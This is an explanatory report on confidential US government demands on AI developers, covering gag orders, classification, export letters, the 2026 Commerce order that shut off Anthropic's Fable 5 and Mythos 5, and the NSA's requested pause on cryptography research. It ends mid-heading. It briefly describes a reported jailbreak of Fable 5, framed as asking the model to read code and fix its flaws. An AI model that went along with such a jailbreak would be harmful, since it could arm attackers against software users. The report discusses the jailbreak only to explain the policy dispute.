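# Confidential Government Demands on AI Developers: What Staff, Boards and the Public May or Must Be Told

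## What a confidential government demand is and who might be told of it

A confidential government demand is a request or order that a government makes of a company and tells, or expects, the company to keep secret. Telephone companies, banks and defense contractors have received such demands for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to them. In 2026, US officials went well beyond the usual requests for customers' records and wanted a say in which models were released and when, who could use them, and what the companies' researchers worked on.

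Whoever receives a confidential government demand has to decide who else may be told. Sometimes a law settles this, but often a few executives and lawyers must work out whether the law forbids disclosure, requires it, or leaves the decision to them.

### What governments have sought

The most routine demands are for user records, such as who holds an account or what that person typed into a chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received 620 requests for non-content data (roughly, account details) in the first half of 2026, 146 for content, and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI says it leaves national security requests out of its main table because the US government makes companies report them separately and only in ranges. These requests include national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that no judge has to approve. Anthropic,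 which makes the Claude models, publishes its national security figures once a year, after a year's delay.

Other demands concern what a developer researches or who can use its models. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's eavesdropping and code-breaking service, had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models.

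Later the same month, OpenAI delayed the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 telling agencies to set up a scheme for government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, but Fortune (2026) described that scheme as voluntary. After more government testing, OpenAI set the general launch for July 9.

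Governments also challenge the limits that developers place on their products. Anthropic's relations with the US government broke down in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Agencies also want models on classified networks, the closed computer systems on which they handle secret material. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says governments are beginning to use the most advanced systems for national security work. A classified contract can bar a developer's employees from telling even close colleagues what they work on.

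Officials and companies sometimes disagree about what has passed between them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source said the administration had given GPT-5.6 the green light, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said timing was entirely up to the companies. OpenAI also described its delay as voluntary, though it came two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market. An informal request, meaning one that no statute, court order or contract obliges the company to meet, can put considerable pressure on a company when the government also has binding powers it could use.

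### Three sources of silence

Whether a government demand is binding does not determine whether it is secret. Anthropic complied with the Commerce order as a legal directive and disclosed it publicly the same day. The NSA's approach to the laboratories was a request, but the talks behind it stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. A company may stay silent because of a nondisclosure order, because the information is classified, because it chooses to, or for a combination of these reasons.

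A nondisclosure order, often called a gag order, is a legal command not to reveal a demand or its contents. It comes with a particular demand, and national security letters usually include such an order. The order binds the recipient even if nothing in the demand is otherwise secret. For example, it would bar a company from revealing that the government had asked for a customer's account details, even though those details are not a state secret.

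Classification, by contrast, applies to the information itself. Once the government formally marks information as secret, everyone who lawfully holds it has a duty to protect it. The government doesn't need to issue a new secrecy order each time a cleared engineer opens a file.

Where neither applies, the company is mostly keeping quiet by choice. Officials may ask for discretion, or only hint at it, and executives go along because they agree that disclosure would do harm, because the government is a customer, or because they don't want to annoy a regulator. A company may also sign a confidentiality agreement, which binds it like any other contract, though it was free not to sign. OpenAI chose to speak when it released GPT-5.6, telling customers in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that the limited release came at the government's request. It added that it did not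 think such a process should "become the long-term default."

These situations can look alike from inside a company. An employee who asks about a cancelled project hears "we can't talk about that" in every case, including when the company could answer but would rather not.

### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, published as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets out the main US rules on classification. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make the initial decision to classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. They classify information as Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be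 exceptionally grave.

The order's most important condition for an AI developer is that officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. On a plain reading, then, a finding that a private laboratory makes with its own money and staff does not become classified merely because an official finds it alarming or asks the company to keep quiet. The same finding could be classified if the laboratory made it under a government contract and it concerned a subject on the order's list, which includes cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

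A classified document must show its classification level and which passages are unclassified, so readers can tell which parts they might be able to share. A spoken briefing has no markings, so the listener has to ask what is classified. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People who lawfully hold classified information may challenge its status through the responsible agency, but the order gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court.

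To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A clearance is the government's approval for that person to see information up to a given level. The government grants it after a background investigation, under a companion order whose text appears in vLex's *Access to Classified Information*. A person has a need-to-know if executive branch officials judge that they require the specific information to perform, or help with, a lawful government function. This does not depend on rank, so a chief executive with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to read the files of a project in which he plays no part. Agencies are also supposed to establish that someone needs access before they start the clearance process, so a company cannot easily build up a reserve of cleared employees in case they are useful later.

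Information stays classified even after it leaks and a newspaper prints it, so cleared employees may be unable to discuss it with colleagues who have read the story.

So far, security clearances have mostly applied to people who do government work. In December 2026, the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research across the AI industry. The Jerusalem Post noted that governments have rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended its proposals to be formal rules.

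### Staff, board and public

Staff include the engineer who must carry out a demand, the safety researcher whose tests it disrupts, and thousands of people it does not affect. The board of directors supervises the executives, and its members are often outsiders with other jobs and no security clearance. The public includes customers, investors, reporters and voters.

For each audience the law may forbid the company to speak, require it to, or leave the decision to the company. The prohibitions come mostly from nondisclosure orders and classification. Duties to speak come from elsewhere, chiefly corporate law for directors and securities law for investors, and an official's request for discretion does not cancel them. Between the two lies a wide area in which a company may speak and need not. In outline:

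| Source of silence | Staff | Board | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure order | May tell those whom the order or statute allows, such as people needed to comply; must not tell others | The same test applies; a board seat is not in itself an exemption | Must not tell, apart from any counts the law permits |
| Classified information | May tell only people with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need-to-know | The same test applies | Must not tell |
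| Company's own choice | May tell | May tell, and sometimes must | May tell, and sometimes must |

No general US statute appears to give employees a right to learn of government demands on their employer. Federal law requires employers to warn workers about some things, such as hazardous chemicals and mass layoffs, but not about requests from intelligence agencies. Employees therefore tend to learn of a demand because someone needs their help with it, because it applies to them directly, as the Commerce order did to Anthropic's foreign staff, or because management decides to tell them.

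### What leaks cost and what secrecy costs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the GPT-5.6 request at a question-and-answer session on a Wednesday, according to two people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. By Thursday the press had reported the plan, and on Friday OpenAI published its own account. Secrecy mattered little in this case because the company was about to announce the release anyway. It matters more when the FBI asks for a suspect's chat records, because a suspect who learns of the request within a day has time to destroy evidence.

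Disclosure is even riskier when the findings are dangerous. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work on encryption and use it to break codes. Each additional person who knows the details is another person a spy could approach. Altman accepted much of this reasoning. On a podcast in December, he said the government should decide "who sees what when" in such research.

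Secrecy weakens a company's internal checks, because the people who run them can review only what they know about. If three executives agree to loosen a model's safeguards for an agency and tell nobody, the safety team will keep testing a version that the agency does not use. Directors cannot question the agreement if they have never heard of it, and a worker who notices something odd cannot tell whether it is an authorized exception or misconduct.

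Outsiders are in a similar position. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that its reasons for keeping this quiet were not clear. He did, however, consider the government's handling of the encryption problem smart. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies in the voluntary testing program. The White House finalized the program's framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

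*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warned in May, when the White House called off the signing of the executive order, that without the order government access would run through back channels "with no stable rules at all." Trump signed a nearly identical order within days, but rules that outsiders cannot read meet only part of that complaint. The government also raised suspicion by not publishing its reasons for the Commerce order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, some observers speculated that the government was singling Anthropic out after their earlier quarrel, and public guidance could have put that suspicion to rest.

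The two concerns conflict less often than they seem to. A thief wants the method, while a director or safety reviewer can often do without it and needs to know only that a demand exists, who made it and what the company has agreed to do. OpenAI and Anthropic made roughly this distinction in December, when they announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet but kept the techniques secret. Withholding the method isn't always enough. In a criminal investigation, the demand's existence may itself need to be kept secret, and the news about encryption helped set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin even without the techniques.

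A company that receives a demand handles it in roughly the following order. Its lawyers establish what the demand is and whether anything forbids disclosure. If it is an informal request, executives decide whether to agree to it and on what terms. If it comes with a nondisclosure order, they decide whether to obey the order or challenge it in court, and they usually have to obey it during the challenge. They then decide what to tell the board, what to tell staff about classified contracts, and how safety and security reviewers can keep doing their jobs. Workers also need a lawful way to report wrongdoing, even when the facts are classified. The company then decides what to tell investors and the public. If it operates in several countries, it may have to repeat the process under another government's rules.

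## Establishing what the demand is and whether it forbids disclosure

A confidential demand may come as a court order, a letter from a cabinet secretary, a clause in a draft contract or a phone call. On the day it arrives, the company's lawyers have to find out whether the company must comply and whether it must keep the demand secret. They have to answer each question separately, by checking the document and the law it cites.

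### Questions for the first day

The developer should first confirm that the demand is genuine. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. Calling the agency back on a number the company already holds guards against such forgeries. The signature also matters legally, because Congress gives many powers to particular officials. For example, only a senior official at FBI headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office can sign a national security letter.

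The lawyers then look for the statute. A binding demand normally cites one, and if it doesn't, they should ask the official which law he relies on. "National security" is not a sufficient answer, because it gives a reason for using a power without identifying the power. An oral demand can still be binding. Export rules, for example, let the Commerce Department impose some license requirements orally, with written notice to follow within two working days. But if the official can't cite a statute, court order or contract, the demand is probably an informal request, even if the official is senior.

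To determine whether the company must stay silent, its lawyers look for an actual order not to disclose and a law that allows the official to give it. If they find both, they work out what the order covers, which might be the existence of the demand, the name of the customer, or only some technical material that came with the demand. Most nondisclosure orders let the company tell its lawyers and the employees who have to carry out the work. The lawyers also look for an end date or, if there is none, a way to request a review.

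The company should check each page and attachment for classification markings, because an unclassified letter can have a classified annex. If classified material has reached someone without a clearance, the company should secure it and call the agency. Forwarding it to the legal department for an opinion would make the exposure worse.

This may take a few hours or days, and the company can reasonably keep the news within a small group in the meantime. One person should start an access list recording whom the company has told, when and why. If a nondisclosure order applies, the list helps show that the company obeyed it. If none applies, the company had no legal ground for asking people to keep quiet, and executives can use the list to release them from that request.

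The table gives the usual position in US law. The wording of a particular order may differ.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company obey? | Does it forbid disclosure? | Whom the company may tell | How long the secrecy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | Senior FBI official, without a judge | Yes, unless a court sets it aside | Usually, if the FBI certifies that disclosure could do harm | People needed to comply, lawyers, others the FBI approves | Until the FBI or a court ends it; the FBI reviews it at set points |
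| Foreign intelligence surveillance order or directive | A special court, or the attorney general and the director of national intelligence | Yes, unless a court sets it aside | Yes | People needed to carry it out and lawyers, with clearances where the papers are classified | Usually no fixed end |
| Court order with a gag | Judge | Yes | Yes, within its wording | Those the wording allows, usually lawyers and staff needed to comply | As long as the judge sets, often a year or less |
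| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Yes | Not by itself | Anyone, but it may not release the controlled technology to them without a license | None |
| Defense Production Act order | Defense Department or another authorized agency | Yes, with limited grounds for refusal | Not by itself | Anyone, unless the contract is classified or has a secrecy clause | None, unless the contract sets a period |
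| Invention secrecy order | Commissioner for Patents, at an agency's request | Yes | Yes, as to the invention | People who already knew of the invention, and those a permit covers | Up to a year, renewable; longer in wartime |
| Contract clause | The agency and the company, by agreement | Yes, as a contract | If it says so | Those the clause allows | As the contract provides |
| Informal request | Any official | No | No | Anyone, subject to the company's other duties | None |

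National security letters, surveillance orders and most court gag orders concern customers' data, and technology companies have long experience with them. Defense Production Act orders, invention secrecy orders and "is informed" letters are less familiar to AI developers, and can apply to a developer's own products and research.

### Defense Production Act orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. Under Title I, an agency can place a "rated order", which a company must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. A valid rated order carries a priority rating, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized person and a statement that the rules on rated orders apply. The company has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. It must reject an order it cannot fill by the delivery date, and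 it may reject one for an item it does not supply or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

It is unclear how the exception for items "not supplied" would apply to AI. A developer that sells a model with safeguards could argue that it does not supply the model without them, and an agency could reply that the two are one product with different settings. The Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to use the act against Anthropic, but that threat did not settle what the statute allows.

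The act imposes no general duty of silence on a company that receives a rated order. Its rules require some disclosure, because the company must pass the rating on to suppliers whose goods or services it needs to fill the order. Any secrecy comes from classification or a clause in the contract.

Another part of the act lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that policy in January 2025. The act restricts the publication of confidential information that companies hand over. This restriction mainly protects companies from officials who might reveal their business secrets, and it does not generally stop a company from discussing its own reports. Congress renews most of the act for limited periods, so the lawyers also need to check that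 the power an agency cites is still in force.

### Invention secrecy orders

Under the patent statute (35 U.S.C. 181), the Patent Office lets defense agencies inspect patent applications that might bear on national security. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. This applies even if the agency did not pay for the research and has no stake in it. Officials may therefore be able to obtain a secrecy order on a private laboratory's discovery even when they have no power to classify it.

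The government can use Section 181 to order secrecy only if the laboratory has applied for a patent. If a company keeps a method as a trade secret, or never tries to patent a piece of mathematics, the Patent Office has no application to act on. Section 181 would therefore have done little to help the NSA stop AI laboratories from discussing code-breaking research they had not tried to patent.

Where an order applies, it covers the invention itself, including details that aren't in the application papers and haven't been published. The owner may not reveal the invention to anyone who did not know of it before the order, even an employee, without the commissioner's consent or a permit. Permits often allow the owner to share the invention with people who need it for government work. The order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner renews it if the agency certifies that the need continues.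 The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Willful disclosure can bring up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university's chancellor objected publicly, and the government lifted the order within months.

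### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter is a private letter in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a particular kind of transaction carries an unacceptable risk and requires an export license, effective immediately. Ordinarily, an exporter works out from published rules whether its product, the destination and the customer call for a license. The letter does not bind the company's competitors unless they get letters too.

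BIS can issue the letters quickly because it does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review license applications, so BIS can impose a license requirement with less consultation than it needs to grant a license.

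BIS has used the letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede public restrictions, as Just Security notes. The government does not publish the letters, but recipients have disclosed them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told investors in 2022 and 2025 about notices restricting its sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS notifies companies "confidentially," and BIS does send the letters privately. The export control statute's confidentiality provision generally requires the department to keep companies' license filings from the public. It contains no general ban on a company announcing that it has received a letter.

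### The deemed-export rule

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, when an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled technical file in a San Francisco office, the employer needs a license if it would need one to send the file to India. US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not "foreign persons" under the rule, so releasing technology to them is not an export. An employer that excludes everyone born abroad goes further than the rule requires and may break the law against citizenship discrimination.

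A release occurs only if the person learns something about the technology. Reading a design on a screen or hearing a colleague explain it can be enough. BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, according to Harvard Law Review. If a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are controlled, an employee who works directly with them probably receives controlled technology. It is much less clear that a customer receives it by typing a question and reading the reply.

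The rule restricts access to technology but does not forbid anyone to discuss the restriction. A company that locks a foreign engineer out of a model can tell her that a Commerce Department order is the reason.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter about both, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

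The letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported either model to any country or released it to a foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the terms in more detail. They covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. Anthropic had to apply for licenses through the department's online portal. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, and violations would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties."

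Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)) on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second was a regulation (15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)) that lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter asserted such a risk but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic reported that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

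The deemed-export rule, at least as the government read it, excluded Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control of this kind could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Reddie (2026) allows in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown cut off people whom the US government had little reason to fear. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while they were evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech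 sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Whether the letter required secrecy

None of the published accounts of the letter's terms mentions a ban on disclosing it. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies, and the terms they reported concern licenses, the movement of the models and penalties for unlicensed exports. Bloomberg published the letter itself on June 16, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. The essay examines the letter's legal grounds at length and mentions no such ban either. It calls the document "a secret letter," but the letter was secret only in that the government sent it privately and did not publish it.

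Anthropic put out its statement within hours. The statement disclosed the order's existence, scope and time of arrival, and explained how the company understood the government's reasons and why it disagreed. It described the reported jailbreak in general terms, as asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, but gave no instructions for reproducing it. Officials did not treat the letter's existence as secret either. One confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Lutnick later announced its withdrawal in a post on X.

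The order was therefore binding and backed by criminal penalties, but Anthropic was free to announce it. Anthropic did so, which let outsiders respond while the order was still in force. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, which other models could do the same things, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily. A customer went to court on June 23.

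The public may not hear of a demand even when no nondisclosure order applies. Anthropic had little choice but to say something, because hundreds of millions of people had just lost access to a product. If the letter had barred exports to a single foreign customer, the company would have been just as free to announce it but much less likely to do so.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." Semafor's *US releases powerful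 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. On paper, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's post on X, in which he attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no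 promise of a hearing or appeal. The public had learned of the original order within hours, but Spencer Fane notes that the commitments' specific terms remained undisclosed.

### The dispute over the letter's legality

Lawyers disagreed mainly about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object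 code, yet the rules do not count giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, seems similar to that kind of reconstruction.

On the other side, Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that an advanced model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to govern. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might fit that definition if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. This argument is stronger for particular answers than for the whole model, which is what the letter controlled.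 To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

The letter's scope raised a separate difficulty, because the military intelligence regulation concerns listed countries, while the order applied to foreigners from any country, including close allies. Mayer Brown found that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on that ground "without precedent." The four members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler partly answered them in July, testifying that there had been no interagency review and that, in his view, the law did not require one.

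The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If Sacks is right, the binding order came only after Anthropic refused an informal request.

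Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who lost access to Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The government withdrew the controls a week after the suit began. In November, Commerce addressed a related problem in a published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and invited comments on it. The rule restricts exports of chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not specify whether answering a foreigner's question with an AI model is an export.

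Doubts like these do not entitle the recipient to ignore an order. Willful violations of the export control act can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic complied while saying publicly that it disagreed. Asking officials for their reasons in writing is still worthwhile, since a court may later have to judge those reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record offered to justify the government's earlier ban on Anthropic's products as "slim."

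### Common errors

The word "confidential" at the top of a letter usually expresses the sender's wish, and it creates no legal duty for a recipient who has agreed to nothing. But Confidential is also a classification level. A properly classified document identifies the official who classified it, the reason, and when the classification ends. If the word appears without those details, the lawyers should ask the agency what it means before they assume that it is either a formality or an order. Labels such as "law enforcement sensitive" and "controlled unclassified information" set handling rules for government employees, and for contractors whose contracts require them to comply, but on their own they do not forbid disclosure by a company that merely receives a labeled document.

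Another mistake is to apply the same disclosure rule to everything about a demand. A company that is allowed to announce an order may still have to protect what officials said about it in a classified briefing, and may need a license before showing the technology to a foreign colleague. Managers also make the reverse mistake when they hear that a model is under export control and conclude that nobody may mention the order.

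Companies also make mistakes by reading only the first letter. The three letters Lutnick sent in June had different effects on the two models and on Anthropic's foreign staff, so an employee working from an old summary could easily have broken the rules or stayed locked out for no reason.

Executives sometimes say "we are legally barred from discussing this" when they would simply prefer not to. If no law bars them, the statement is false, and a director or investor who relies on it may stop asking questions that the company could have answered. In that case, "we have decided not to discuss it" is accurate and leaves people free to ask why.

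## Handling a request that has no legal force

A company is free to refuse an informal government request, but this is usually the hardest kind of demand to govern. No statute limits what an official can ask for in a phone call to an executive, and no judge reviews the call, whereas a statute limits what the FBI can demand in a national security letter, and the recipient can go to court. Usually no law forbids the company to disclose an informal request, but the few people who know about it often tell nobody and may not write down what they agreed to.

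Refusing can harm a developer, because the official may represent a regulator or a customer. The NSA has been trying to adopt AI faster, according to Defense One (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the New York Times, reports that the White House chief of staff approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency. The Pentagon had by then labeled the company a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had reason to value good relations with the NSA.

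### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They spoke to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. VandeHei reported that the work was going much faster than the companies had expected. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not yet done so.

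The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied this. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google's research had come to a virtual standstill in November. Nobody had reported that pause before, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. The Reuters report, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

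OpenAI's pause became public first. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported on November 30 that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November.

Reporters disagree about how far the companies complied. Reuters' sources said all three had paused, while VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all of them had. The two accounts may differ partly because "pause" can mean several things. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that OpenAI did not stop its cryptography work altogether, but told staff not to ask the models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research. That would fit the New York Times' account, in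 which a small team could continue the work.

On November 30, more than a month into its reported pause, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, with results from unreleased Claude models. It may have finished the research before October, or the pause may never have covered that subject. Unless someone has written down which work a request covers, the company's own researchers may not know whether they are complying.

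Accounts differ on whether the NSA made a request or gave an order. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, refers to an "order to halt" and dates it to the week before his article, although he also writes that Anthropic stopped in October. Reuters calls it a request, and no one has publicly identified a statute or contract behind it.

### Who inside the companies knew

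OpenAI's researchers knew they had to stop certain work and knew Chen's reason. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and compared the danger to recent flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Free Press Journal also reports that OpenAI moved its research on breaking encryption to a need-to-know basis. The newspaper's account of Chen's message does not mention the NSA.

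In June, by contrast, Altman had been open with employees about the GPT-5.6 request. He added in a memo that OpenAI had told officials a limited release was "not our preferred long term model," as Axios reported. Staff could then judge both the request and the company's response. If Chen did not mention the NSA to his researchers in November, they could dispute his view of the danger but had no reason to ask what the agency wanted or whether OpenAI had to agree.

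Less is public about the other two companies. Reuters' sources described frustrated researchers and cryptographers, so the people whose work had stopped clearly noticed. There is no public account of what managers at Anthropic and Google told them about why it had stopped, or of what any of the three boards knew.

Some people outside the AI laboratories also knew part of the story. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote on December 2 that "we were briefed on something" and that he couldn't yet give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). A competitor's or supplier's chief executive may therefore have known more than an engineer whose project had stopped.

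### Whether the pause was justified

On the December podcast in which he defended the government's role, Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. A good practical argument supports him. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years, and a weakness no one else has found does no harm in the meantime. If the laboratories look for more weaknesses before the replacements are in place, they create secrets that a spy could steal.

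Critics doubt that a pause at three American companies keeps anything secret for long. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Defenders also lose time if a rival finds a weakness first.

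An older case gives some support to both sides. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack many ciphers. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, wrote in 1994 that IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. The method stayed secret for about sixteen years, until the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found it independently and published it. In the meantime, IBM protected its own cipher against the attack, but designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that were vulnerable to it.

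Such a secret would probably not last sixteen years now. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within the same few months, though they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. A short pause while organizations replace vulnerable systems is therefore easier to defend than an open-ended one, but nobody had announced an end date by early December.

### The proposed clearances and first look

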